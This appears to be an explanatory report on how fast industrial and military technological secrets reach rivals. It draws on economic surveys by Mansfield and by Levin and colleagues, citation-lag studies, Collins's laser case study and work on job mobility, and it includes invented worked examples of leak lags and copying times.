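# How quickly industrial and military technological secrets leak to rivals

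## What does it mean for a secret to leak, and how is the delay measured?

A technological secret is knowledge of how to make or do something that a firm or state withholds from its rivals because it gains from being the only one to have it. Rivals read, ask around, hire, steal, take products apart and do their own research, and many end up with the same technology. How long that takes matters to a company deciding whether research will pay and to a government with a new weapon. More recently, it has also come to matter to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who must decide how closely to guard their methods.

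*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why knowledge is hard to keep from others. Anyone who buys a piece of information can reproduce it at little or no cost. A firm that puts its knowledge to productive use reveals at least part of it, and employees who change firms take it with them. Legal rights give only partial protection because it is hard to define where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. Arrow's argument was theoretical, and he gave no estimate of how fast secrets leak.

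### Four things a rival can acquire

The "secret" of a technology is usually a bundle of four things, which reach rivals at very different speeds.

The easiest kind of secret to learn is that something is possible, or that somebody is attempting it. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb could work. A rival that knows only this still has to find out what to build, but it no longer has to wonder whether the search can succeed. In an example from Arrow, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Another inventor who then examines chemically related metals is using that discovery, although he has copied nothing.

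A secret can also be a design, such as drawings, formulas, dimensions, computer code or a list of steps. MacKenzie and Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, call this explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* adopts their definition of it as knowledge that can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Anyone who obtains the file therefore has the whole design at once.

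Know-how makes the design work. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) describes it as the accumulated practical skill that lets someone do a thing smoothly and efficiently. An engineer can explain some of it over the telephone. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and which documents do not fully convey. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that such knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. It adds that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and building them again would partly mean reinventing them.

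Even experts misjudge how much of this skill a project needs. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, at first expected the difficulty to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. According to an article in The Independent, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

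Materials and plant are not knowledge, so a rival must still obtain them after stealing a secret. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a nuclear weapon requires besides the will to have one. It includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money, specialists in materials and electronics, institutions able to run a very large construction project, and somewhere to build and test the device. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

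### Three delays in one invented case

Three delays are easy to confuse. The leak lag is the time from when the holder makes a decision or discovery until a rival knows of it. Imitation time runs from when the rival starts work on its own copy until the copy is in use or on sale. The lead is the time between the holder and the rival reaching the same working capability. These delays can differ widely in length. Suppose a glassmaker discovers a new coating process and a competitor eventually matches it. The leak lag ends when the competitor learns of the discovery, imitation time begins when the competitor starts work on a copy, and the lead is the time between the glassmaker getting the process working and the competitor doing the same.

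| Month | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The holder's laboratory discovers the process |
| 10 | An equipment supplier describes the process to the rival's engineers |
| 16 | The rival starts work on a copy |
| 24 | The holder's factory makes coated glass reliably |
| 42 | The rival puts its own coated glass on sale, but scraps much of what it makes |
| 47 | The rival's factory matches the holder's quality and output |

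The leak lag is 10 months, the imitation time is 26 months (from month 16 to month 42) and the lead is 23 months (from month 24 to month 47). Somebody could truthfully report any of these as the time the secret lasted. They fit together like this:

lead = leak lag + wait before starting + imitation time + time to draw level after the first copy − the holder's own development time

or, in months, 23 = 10 + 6 + 26 + 5 − 24.

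The subtraction at the end is needed because a rival that hears the news while the holder is still developing the technology can work in parallel, which shortens the lead before the holder has anything to sell. If the rival had heard nothing until month 24 and everything else had stayed the same, the lead would have been 37 months.

In practice, other things would not stay the same. A rival with the full design should copy faster than one that has heard only a rumour, and a rival that waits for the finished glass can buy a sheet and examine it. So a longer leak lag may come with a longer or a shorter imitation time, depending on what finally leaks. There is also more than one leak lag, since the competitor might have known by month 3 that the glassmaker was working on coatings but learned only in month 10 how the process worked. Mansfield, who surveyed 100 American firms on how fast such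 information reached rivals, therefore asked separately about development decisions and the detailed workings of a new product or process.

Researchers also use different end points for the delay. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, measures imitation time from the start of the imitator's applied research to the date the imitation goes on sale. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked how long a competitor would need "to have a significant impact on the market". In the glass case, the delay ends at month 42 by Mansfield's definition and probably later by the other.

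### How knowledge reaches a rival

Levin and colleagues asked 650 research executives from 130 lines of business in American manufacturing how well different ways of learning about a competitor's technology worked. The executives rated each one from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The average ratings for new production processes and for new products are below.

| Route | What happens | Processes | Products |
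| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | The holder's staff write papers or speak at technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Patents | The holder discloses an invention in return for legal protection | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talk | Employees of the two firms discuss their work | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Hiring | The rival recruits the holder's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reverse engineering | The rival works out how a product was made by examining it | 4.07 | 4.83 |
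| The rival's own research | The rival investigates the problem in its own laboratory | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Theft | Someone takes the information by burglary, bribery or hacking | not asked | not asked |

The executives also rated licensing highly (4.58 and 4.62), but a holder who sells a licence has chosen to share.

The top score for the rival's own research does not show that rivals usually succeed without a leak, because the category includes both independent rediscovery, in which a rival finds the same thing without any information from the holder, and laboratory work that a firm does to find out what a competitor has done. One executive described the latter to Levin and colleagues as a useful complement to his firm's other research.

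Conversation scores lowest on average, yet firms in some industries learn a great deal that way. Von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, and ten of the firms reported routinely trading know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone at another mill, who refused if the answer was vital to his own firm and otherwise helped, expecting help in return. One mill had kept a small rolling technique secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it. It apparently lost that advantage when its production people explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting. The averages of Levin and colleagues hide such industries. In one group of 43 lines of business, conversation scored 4.8 and hiring 5.1 as ways to learn about processes.

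Much of this is legal. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) adds that the value must come from the information not being generally known or easy to find out by proper means. Until 2016, the test was what the public knew. Congress then changed it to what another person who could profit from the information knew, and that person will usually be a competitor. The statute counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means, and explicitly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. Counting court cases therefore misses most of the routes in the table.

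A rival that obtains a secret must also be able to use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability rests mainly on what the firm already knows, and they cite research showing that firms with their own research and development make better use of outside knowledge. They find the same pattern in individuals, as students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Absorptive capacity takes time to build, and Cohen and Levinthal warn that a firm that neglects a field early may shut itself out of it later. The same leaked document can therefore save one rival years of work and be almost useless to another, so imitation time depends on the two competitors as well as the technology.

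### Why the delays are hard to measure

Secrets that never leaked are mostly missing from the record. If ten firms each hold a secret, and six of the secrets leak after one year while the other four last through a ten-year observation period, a historian who collects only known leaks will report an average of one year. Counting the four survivors at ten years each raises the average to 4.6 years, and even that is a minimum, since those four have not leaked yet. Unnoticed leaks make secrets appear to last longer than they did, because the holder still believes the secret is safe.

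Mansfield and his colleagues gathered imitation times for 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, he used the innovating firms' detailed estimates, which he regarded as reliable. That was sensible, but it means that nearly three in ten of the figures are forecasts of imitation that had not yet happened. Commercial failures may also lack an imitation time, because rivals have little reason to copy them. Mansfield left them out when he tested what made imitation within four years more likely.

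Holders of a secret are also unreliable sources on what their rivals know. Von Hippel could check who had developed a well-known innovation by asking several firms, but he could not check what managers told him about trading know-how. Top managers at steel minimills usually knew about the trading and approved of it. In some other industries he found engineers trading more or less covertly, so a manager there would probably date a leak too late.

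Levin and colleagues acknowledge that their data are informed opinions with considerable measurement error. They asked executives about their industry in general, partly so that nobody would have to reveal his own firm's practices. The answers were on a seven-point scale with no natural anchor, so one person's 4 may be another's 6. One manager asked whether they meant large, medium or small compressors, since he thought the technologies were fundamentally different. When they invited him to mark where his answers differed by size, he marked nothing. The broad ranking of routes held up under several ways of weighting the answers, so it deserves more trust than any single score.

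Historical cases avoid the trouble with opinions because they come with firm dates, but those dates usually show when the rival finished, not when it learned the secret. In the glass case, an outsider who saw only months 24 and 47 could correctly compute a lead of 23 months but couldn't tell when the secret leaked, or whether it leaked at all. A supplier may have talked in month 10. The rival may have had the complete design in month 1 and spent nearly four years learning to make it work. Or the rival's own chemists may have discovered the process in month 20 without any leak, in which case no amount of secrecy would have extended the holder's lead.

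Publication dates have much the same defect. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace how ideas spread through the American economy, and reports that the most common lag between firms is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a firm can cite a discovery only after reading about it, doing some work of its own and writing that up, so these lags include the citing firm's research time as well as the time the news took to reach it.

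## How soon do rival firms learn about a new product or process?

Rivals generally learn how a new product or process works within about a year. News of a firm's decision to develop one takes about 12 to 18 months to reach them, on average. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, Mansfield's 1985 survey of 100 American firms, is the source of both figures. According to Mansfield, nobody had studied the question systematically before.

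The two delays start from different events. Rivals hear of a development decision 12 to 18 months after the firm makes it. The year for technical details starts when development ends, at least as the economists Adams, Clemmons and Stephan summarise Mansfield's result in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*. Suppose a firm commits to a project in month 0 and has a working product in month 36. On Mansfield's averages, rivals hear of the project between months 12 and 18 and understand the product by about month 48. For 30 to 36 months, they know what the firm is trying to do but not how. If the project took only six months, rivals would have the details by about month 18 and might learn of the decision at almost the same time.

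A decision to develop a new product or process stays secret for longer than the workings of the finished product or process. This is probably because the decision can be kept among a few managers and researchers, whereas a product has to go to customers and a process needs equipment suppliers and operators.

### What the averages hide

Mansfield's figures are firms' own estimates of what their competitors knew. They may be too long because firms often notice a leak late. They may also be too short, because managers asked about leaks may think first of the ones that hurt, and those may have been unusually fast. It is hard to say which error is larger. Mansfield wrote of a later survey of 94 firms, in *Unauthorized Use of Intellectual Property*, that such data have well-known limitations but can be useful with proper caution.

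The firms were all American, and the data are about four decades old. Engineers then traded news by telephone and at meetings, so the same survey today could well find shorter delays, though it could also find longer ones if firms have become more careful. This research also covers start-ups poorly. For his work on patents in the same period, Mansfield drew a random sample of 100 firms from 12 industries, excluding very small ones. Levin and colleagues left out companies without publicly traded securities, and they acknowledge that this under-represents small new ventures, which are an important source of innovation.

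Industries could also differ widely around an average of a year. Levin and colleagues sorted their 130 lines of business into three groups according to how rivals learn about new processes. In 68 of them, rivals relied mostly on licences and their own research, and conversation with the innovator's employees scored only 3.2 out of 7. In the 43 lines where people were the main route, conversation and hiring both worked well. Nothing worked very well in the remaining 19, where hiring scored 2.4, conversation 3.0, and even a rival's own research only 4.3. The grouping is loose, because industries within a group still differ a good deal, but a process in one of those 19 lines probably leaks more slowly than one in an industry where engineers talk freely.

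The ratings don't measure how quickly rivals learn, because executives judged how effective each route was, not how long it took. The route they rated highest, a rival's own research, may take far longer than a telephone call.

How fast information leaks probably also depends on its value. Schrader surveyed 294 technically oriented middle managers at American specialty steel firms and minimills for *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (1990). In the year before the survey, 85 percent of them had received at least one request for specific technical information from a colleague at another firm, and 19 percent had received ten or more. Only 2 percent of those who received requests had never helped. Sixty-one percent rated colleagues at other steel firms 5 or higher out of 7 as a source of technical information, and only colleagues at their own firm ranked significantly higher on average.

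Schrader argues that people choose which information to pass on to rival firms. Steel firms compete mainly on quality, price and service. Advice on keeping strings of lead out of rolled steel helps a competitor make a better product, so the giver loses by sharing it. Advice on lubricating the bearings of a rolling mill only saves the competitor money, and steel firms set their prices largely independently of such costs, so the giver loses little. An average time to leak therefore combines secrets that firms guard with information they willingly trade.

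Managers also told Schrader of a norm against passing on know-how learned from another firm. A firm may tell a third company that the know-how exists, but should refer that company to the source. One competitor may therefore know a technique for years while another does not, so there is no single date when rivals found out.

Mansfield called this kind of exchange leakage, and thought it was one reason why firms have trouble profiting from their innovations. The answers Schrader collected supported the view that such trading serves the employers' interest. But his respondents were describing their own conduct, and few people would want to admit that they had given away something valuable. He also chose an industry with much technical progress but few radical changes, so the speed at which steelmakers share advice about bearings is a poor guide to how long a radical invention stays secret.

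### Processes are easier to hide than products

Levin and colleagues also asked the executives how well secrecy and other methods protect the competitive advantage of an innovation. These are the average scores on the same seven-point scale.

| Method of protection | New processes | New products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
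| Being first | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Gaining production experience quickly | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales and service | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Secrecy protects processes better than patents do, but patents are better at preventing the copying of products. Levin and colleagues attribute this difference to how firms use the two. A firm can run a process inside its own factory, but it wants to advertise a new product and get it to customers, and anyone who has the product can examine it. This fits the ratings for reverse engineering, which were much higher for products than for processes. It also suggests that Mansfield's single figure for the details of "a new product or process" combines a shorter delay for products with a longer one for processes.

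Industries differ widely here too. Secrecy about processes averaged only 2.8 in 38 of the 130 lines of business, and about 4.6 in the other 92.

Even for processes, secrecy was rated lower than being first or gaining experience quickly. All three tended to be rated highly in the same industries. One interpretation is that secrecy delays rivals while the firm gets better at using the process and moves further ahead.

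Rivals may know the details of a product or process even when executives gave secrecy a high score. The executives were judging whether secrecy protected an advantage, and a firm can keep its advantage after a rival learns the details if the rival needs a long time to use them. In its model of research spending, *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity* distinguishes between how well a firm expects to protect the profits from its own inventions and how much information flows between rivals.

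A firm that patents an invention instead of keeping it secret publishes part of the secret. In his study of 48 new products, Mansfield found two unpatented ones that would have been cheaper and quicker to imitate with a patent, because it would have disclosed essential information that the innovator could otherwise keep to itself. Firms still patented most of what they could. They patented over 80 percent of patentable inventions in drugs and chemicals, and about 60 percent even in industries such as motor vehicles, where the firms unanimously told Mansfield that none of their inventions from 1981 to 1983 had depended on patent protection.

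The electronics firms in Mansfield's sample reported no trend from patents to secrecy, although some observers at the time believed there was one. Those observers pointed to "potting", the practice of sealing a component in epoxy resin so that competitors cannot easily examine it.

In 2000, Cohen, Nelson and John Walsh compared a 1994 Carnegie Mellon University survey with the results of Levin and colleagues and concluded that firms in most industries had come to use secrecy much more heavily to protect new products. They also found that, apart from preventing copying, firms patented mainly to stop rivals from patenting related inventions, to have something to bargain with, and to avoid lawsuits. Chemical firms commonly used patents to block substitutes for their products, while makers of telecommunications equipment and semiconductors used them to force rivals to negotiate. Executives had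 also told Levin and colleagues that they patented to help judge the performance of research staff, and because some developing countries required foreign firms to license technology to a local company before entering the market. So firms disclose a good deal of technology in patents for reasons other than stopping rivals from copying it.

Firms may rely more on secrecy because it works better than it used to, or because leaks have become faster and they are trying harder to stop them. The increase in secrecy that Cohen, Nelson and Walsh found is therefore consistent with Mansfield's one-year lag having shortened to nine months or lengthened to two years.

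### Technology that firms send abroad

Firms often bring their technology closer to foreign rivals by sending it to overseas subsidiaries. Mansfield and Romeo (1980), in *Technology Transfer to Overseas Subsidiaries by U.S.-Based Firms*, studied what American multinationals transferred and how far it leaked to non-American competitors. About 75 percent of the technologies sent to subsidiaries in developed countries from 1969 to 1978 were less than five years old, compared with about 27 percent from 1960 to 1968.

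A technology can still be secret from rivals when a firm transfers it to a foreign subsidiary, so its age at transfer doesn't measure how long it took to leak. But the transfer gives foreign rivals new chances to learn about it through the subsidiary's local staff, suppliers and customers. Mansfield and Romeo's figures show that these chances came much earlier in a technology's life in the 1970s than in the 1960s, but not how often rivals took them. Other research that Mansfield cites, on chemicals, semiconductors and drugs, also found that technology was crossing borders faster than before, even after allowing for several other influences.

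Many firms say they hold back their best technology where they expect to lose it. Mansfield asked 94 firms whether weak legal protection would make them very unlikely to send their newest or most effective technology to a wholly owned subsidiary in each of 16 countries. At least 30 percent said yes for India, Thailand and Nigeria, and fewer than 5 percent did for Japan and Spain. The sample included 16 chemical and drug firms, and 81 percent of those that answered said yes for India. The purpose of the investment also mattered. On average across industries, 80 percent of firms said legal protection strongly affected whether they would build a research laboratory in a country, but only 20 percent said so about a sales office.

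Actual investments matched these answers poorly. Mansfield found no statistically significant tendency for American firms to invest more in the countries and industries where they considered protection stronger. Jeong Lee, whose work Mansfield reports, tested whether 11 large chemical firms put a larger share of their money into sales offices and simple plants where protection was weak, and found no significant correlation for any of them. A few chemical firms did seem to send somewhat newer technology to countries with stronger protection, but Mansfield thought the sample was too small for this to be more than suggestive.

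Mansfield's explanation is that the size of a country's market, its costs and its economic stability often outweigh legal protection. That is plausible, and the firms had told him that protection did not matter for many kinds of investment. There is still reason for caution about the other surveys, because what executives say about guarding technology may differ from what their firms do.

### Why citation lags are so much longer

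*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports lags of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for patented technology. These are several times longer than the delays Mansfield found, but they include the citing firm's own research time, so they do not contradict his findings.

For industrial science, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan took about 230,000 papers from 1981 to 1999 by scientists at 200 American firms with large research budgets, along with some 640,000 citations to them in other company papers. For each combination of years, they divided the number of citations by the number of pairs of papers in which one could have cited the other. That gives the probability that a paper cites another one of a given age. They then fitted a curve, which in simplified form is:

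probability of citation after L years = a × e^(−bL) × (1 − e^(−cL))

The last part rises from zero as more researchers come across the paper, and e^(−bL) falls as the paper goes out of date. The constant a sets the overall level. In their estimates c is far smaller than b, so the curve peaks after about 1/b years, which is the lag they report.

The average citation comes about twice as late as the peak, after roughly 6.6 years for scientific papers and 9.6 years for patents. The same curve implies that a company's paper receives only about 4 percent of its eventual citations from other firms in the first year, and a patent about 2 percent. Even if every rival learned of a discovery within a year, as Mansfield's figures suggest, citations could still peak several years later.

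The peak is also a doubtful measure of how fast news spreads, because in the formula it depends almost entirely on b, the rate at which papers go out of date, and hardly at all on c, the rate at which researchers come across them. In a field where papers go out of date quickly, the lag would be short even if news spread no faster than elsewhere.

Citations within a single firm give a rough idea of how much of the lag is unrelated to secrecy. Researchers can hear about a colleague's result long before it is in print, yet citations to papers from the same firm peak only after about 1.8 years. Subtracting this from 3.3 years leaves 1.5 years as the extra delay for outsiders. That is close to Mansfield's figures, but the match may be partly coincidence. Some of the 1.5 years is the time a journal took to review and print the paper, and colleagues in the same firm probably work on more closely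 related problems.

Firms also decide what to publish, so their most valuable secrets may never enter the data. Company papers cite university research after 3.0 years and research by other companies after 3.3. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan suggest that one possible reason for this gap of about four months is that firms delay publication slightly for strategic reasons. This explanation can apply only to results that firms eventually published. Patent citations are further weakened as evidence of what a rival knew because patent examiners and attorneys often choose them, so an inventor may never have seen a patent that his own cites.

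The differences between industries are probably more reliable than the absolute lags, since all the lags are measured the same way. Research in a given field takes about twice as long to reach the slowest industry as the fastest. It arrives quickly in drugs and biotechnology and in electrical equipment and communications, but slowly in metals and machinery. Slow journals lengthen the lag, while industries whose firms do more of their own research have shorter lags.

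## How long does it take to copy a technology once its details are known?

A firm that copies a competitor's new product takes, on average, about 70 percent as long as the competitor took to develop it. In most industries, research executives expected copying a major innovation to take one to three years. These times vary widely. Some copies take less than half as long as the original, while others take longer than the original, often because the innovator has practical skill that its rivals lack.

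The 70 percent figure comes from a 1981 study by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. They compared each innovator's cost and time with those of a firm imitating the product legally. The study covered the 48 new chemical, drug, electronics and machinery products described earlier, all from major firms in the north-eastern United States. Both times run from applied research to launch, so they exclude any delay before the rival heard of the product and began work on its imitation.

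On average, copying a product cost 65 percent as much as developing the original. But for about half of the products, it cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much. Copying times varied even more, with about half of the copies taking either less than 40 percent of the original development time or longer than the original project. Products that cost more to copy also tended to take longer to copy.

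A rival can usually learn the details of a technology within a year or so, but copying it saves only a third of the cost. This is partly because much of the cost has nothing to do with knowledge. Mansfield counted prototypes, factories, equipment, and the expense of starting production and marketing. Suppose a product costs $10 million, with $4 million for research and design and $6 million for plant and launch. A copier that got the research and design free would still spend 60 percent of the original sum.

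Firms also partly choose how fast they copy. Mansfield had found in earlier work that firms in certain industries can finish a project sooner by spending more, so a firm in no hurry might spend less and take longer. But the slow copies tended to be expensive, so most were probably slow because they were hard to make.

Patents made copying more expensive, but they usually did not keep rivals away for long. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying a product by a median of 11 percent. The increase was about 30 percent for prescription drugs, whose composition rivals could otherwise have worked out cheaply, and about 7 percent for electronics and machinery. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years of launch. Those four years include any time rivals spent learning about the product and deciding to copy it.

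Innovators launched these products anyway. A few could rely on something other than secrecy or patents, such as a well-known brand name. More often, according to Mansfield, innovators expected the product to be profitable even if imitators appeared within a few years.

### Estimates from the rest of manufacturing

Levin and colleagues asked executives in a much wider range of industries how much it would cost, and how long it would take, to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to affect the market. In the table below, the cost column gives the median answer as a share of the innovator's spending on research and development. Each of the other columns shows in how many of 129 lines of business executives expected copying to take the stated time.

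| Innovation | Cost of copying | Up to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years | Not possible in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major product, patented | 76–100% | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |
| Major product, unpatented | 51–75% | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Typical product, patented | 51–75% | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Typical product, unpatented | 26–50% | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Major process, patented | 76–100% | 4 | 72 | 46 | 7 |
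| Major process, unpatented | 51–75% | 22 | 84 | 19 | 4 |
| Typical process, patented | 51–75% | 40 | 73 | 13 | 3 |
| Typical process, unpatented | 51–75% | 74 | 47 | 7 | 1 |

The time needed to copy an innovation depends heavily on its importance. In 85 lines of business, rivals could match a typical unpatented product within a year, but they could match a major one that quickly in only 25. Whether the innovation is a product or a process matters much less. The same executives reported that firms can hide a process more easily than a product, but rivals who set out to copy a process seem to need only slightly longer.

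These estimates apply only to the few competitors able to copy the innovation. In the median line of business, only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation, and six to ten could duplicate a typical one. Other firms would take longer and might never succeed.

Executives in guided missiles, food machinery, electric welding equipment and a few other industries thought patents fairly ineffective, yet they expected copying to be very expensive with or without them. Levin and colleagues presume that such products are complex enough to make reverse engineering costly. In some other industries, executives reported that patents made copying cheaper or quicker, and in many of these they also complained that patent documents disclose too much.

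It is unclear whether these estimates include the time rivals take to learn how a product works. Levin and colleagues compare them with Mansfield's finding that rivals usually understand a new product within 6 to 12 months, and say duplication should take at least that long. That comparison makes sense only if the estimates include learning time. If they do, an estimate of one to three years leaves between zero and two and a half years for the copying itself. Mansfield's ratios do not have this problem, but they cover only four industries.

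Quick copying also doesn't necessarily ruin the innovator. The executives' estimates of copying time had almost no correlation (below 0.15) with their ratings of how well being first, or gaining production experience quickly, protects an innovation. Even if a copy goes on sale after a year, the original may have become cheaper to make by then.

### Why instructions are not enough

About one in seven of the products Mansfield studied cost at least as much to copy as to invent, although the copies were no better than the originals. In a substantial share of these cases, the innovator was technically ahead of its rivals. Often its staff had specialised experience of developing and making related products, which gave them know-how that patents do not disclose. Mansfield says rivals find such know-how hard to get "at least for a period of time".

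*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), a sociological study of laser builders, shows in detail what such know-how consists of. Gas lasers are more powerful at higher pressure, but the electric current then tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses across the gas, at right angles to the beam. It had the resulting TEA laser working in early 1968 and a more sophisticated version by autumn. Both remained classified for two years.

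After announcing the TEA laser in 1970, its Canadian developers published papers, spoke at conferences and received visitors from all over the world. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and a laser laboratory would already have owned much of it. Anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists and, later, those at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass on the technique.

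Several of the people interviewed had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had sent or received staff. Many failed after a first visit and had to go back or telephone again.

Collins heard of two attempts to learn how to build the laser from someone who knew all about it but had never built one, and both failed.

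Even the experts often did not know which details mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone then thought unimportant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience. Another laboratory shared equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory that received the equations found the machining impossible. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckons that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

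One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up without learning why it had failed.

Some of the missing information was not tacit but withheld by scientists who saw other laboratories as competitors. One at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that the work was done, but never enough for others to repeat it. Hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer what the visitors had not thought to ask. More candid articles might have helped, though probably not enough. A later paper included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

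Collins admits that the field he chose probably suits his argument unusually well, because it was new and experimental and few of the scientists could have learned the necessary skills as students. He also accepts that a laboratory might build the laser without help by reinventing it. Industrial copying could be even harder in one respect, because a manufacturer needs a product reliable enough to sell, while a laboratory needs only one laser that works. Scientists told Collins that big lasers often ran perhaps one day in five.

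Scientists who lack the necessary skill can be slow to repeat even a measurement. Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away, about 20 years before anyone in the West repeated their results in 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached Western laboratories. However, 20 years is a poor estimate of copying time, because Western scientists were trying to repeat the measurement for only part of that period.

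### Competitors began to arrive much sooner

Over the twentieth century, the first company to sell a new kind of product had the market to itself for less and less time. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the launch of 46 major new products and the arrival of later competitors. This gap averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the century and 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

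The wait also includes the time competitors needed to learn about the product and decide it was worth making, so copying itself did not necessarily become ten times faster. A firm in 1900 might have known how to make something but seen too few customers to bother. Agarwal and Gort find that the growth of markets contributed to the change, but they attribute most of it to knowledge and skills passing more easily between firms, which reduced the cost advantage of being first. This is plausible given the laser study, because a copier with access to experienced people avoids much of the trial and error.

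The 3.4-year figure agrees fairly well with Mansfield's finding that rivals imitated most successful patented products within four years. Both findings cover products from before 1987, so they can't show whether the time before rivals imitate a product has continued to shrink.

### A worked example

When a copy arrives depends on both when the rival starts and how fast it works. In the earlier example, a firm needs 36 months from deciding to develop a product to launching it. At Mansfield's average ratio, a rival needs about 25 months to copy it (0.70 × 36). This example assumes that the firm's research begins on the day of the decision, that the rival starts work as soon as it has the information it is waiting for, and that the rival's first copy is as good as the original.

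If a rival learns of the decision at month 15, midway through Mansfield's 12 to 18 months, and starts immediately, its copy goes on sale at month 40, 4 months after the original. A more cautious rival might wait for the details and start at month 48, a year after launch. Its copy would go on sale at month 73, 37 months after the original. The 33-month gap between the two copies comes entirely from when the rivals started.

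The assumption that both need 25 months is doubtful. At month 15 there is nothing to copy yet, because the innovator is still 21 months from launch and may not have solved the main problems. A rival that starts then may have to do the whole project itself, which could take the full 36 months. A rival that waits can take apart the finished product and may copy it in 40 percent of the original time, or about 14 months. But if the product depends on know-how that the rival lacks, copying could take as long as the original project, even with all the details. The table shows how much these possibilities matter.

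| What the rival does | Starts (month) | Copying time (months) | On sale (month) | Months after launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts on news of the decision, average speed | 15 | 25 | 40 | 4 |
| Starts on news of the decision, repeats the whole project | 15 | 36 | 51 | 15 |
| Waits for the details, copies quickly | 48 | 14 | 62 | 26 |
| Waits for the details, average speed | 48 | 25 | 73 | 37 |
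| Waits for the details, lacks the know-how | 48 | 36 | 84 | 48 |

The rival that starts early arrives first in every case, but its lead could be as small as 11 months (15 months against 26). It also takes a bigger risk, because the innovator may abandon the project or launch a product that nobody buys, and a rival that waited would then have lost nothing. A firm may therefore have good reason to let a competitor go first, even if it has known about the project for years.

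## How much know-how leaves with employees who change jobs?

Engineers who change jobs carry know-how to rival firms, and contracts that discourage them from moving reduce its spread. How many months the spread takes is much harder to estimate, because most studies use data on job moves, patent citations and earnings, which show how far knowledge travels better than how fast.

### What a departing engineer may take

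Under American law, people who leave a job may use their general skill anywhere, but not their old employer's trade secrets. An engineer with ten years' experience etching silicon may use his sense of why an etch comes out uneven, but he may not use the exact gas mixture that his employer found after two years of trials, even if he has it only in memory.

Much of what an engineer knows falls between general skill and trade secrets. Suppose his employer tried four gas mixtures and three failed. At his next job, the engineer will not suggest those three. Even if he tells nobody about the failures, his new employer avoids the cost of repeating them, and his old employer would find this very hard to prove.

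Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) note that all American states forbid former employees to reveal trade secrets. Employers usually add a non-disclosure agreement, in which the employee promises not to pass on confidential information. Marx and Fleming write in *Non-compete Agreements* that it can be difficult or even impossible to know whether a former employee is keeping that promise. Finding out where the person now works is much easier, so many firms also require a non-compete agreement, in which the employee promises not to work for a competitor or start a competing business for some time after leaving.

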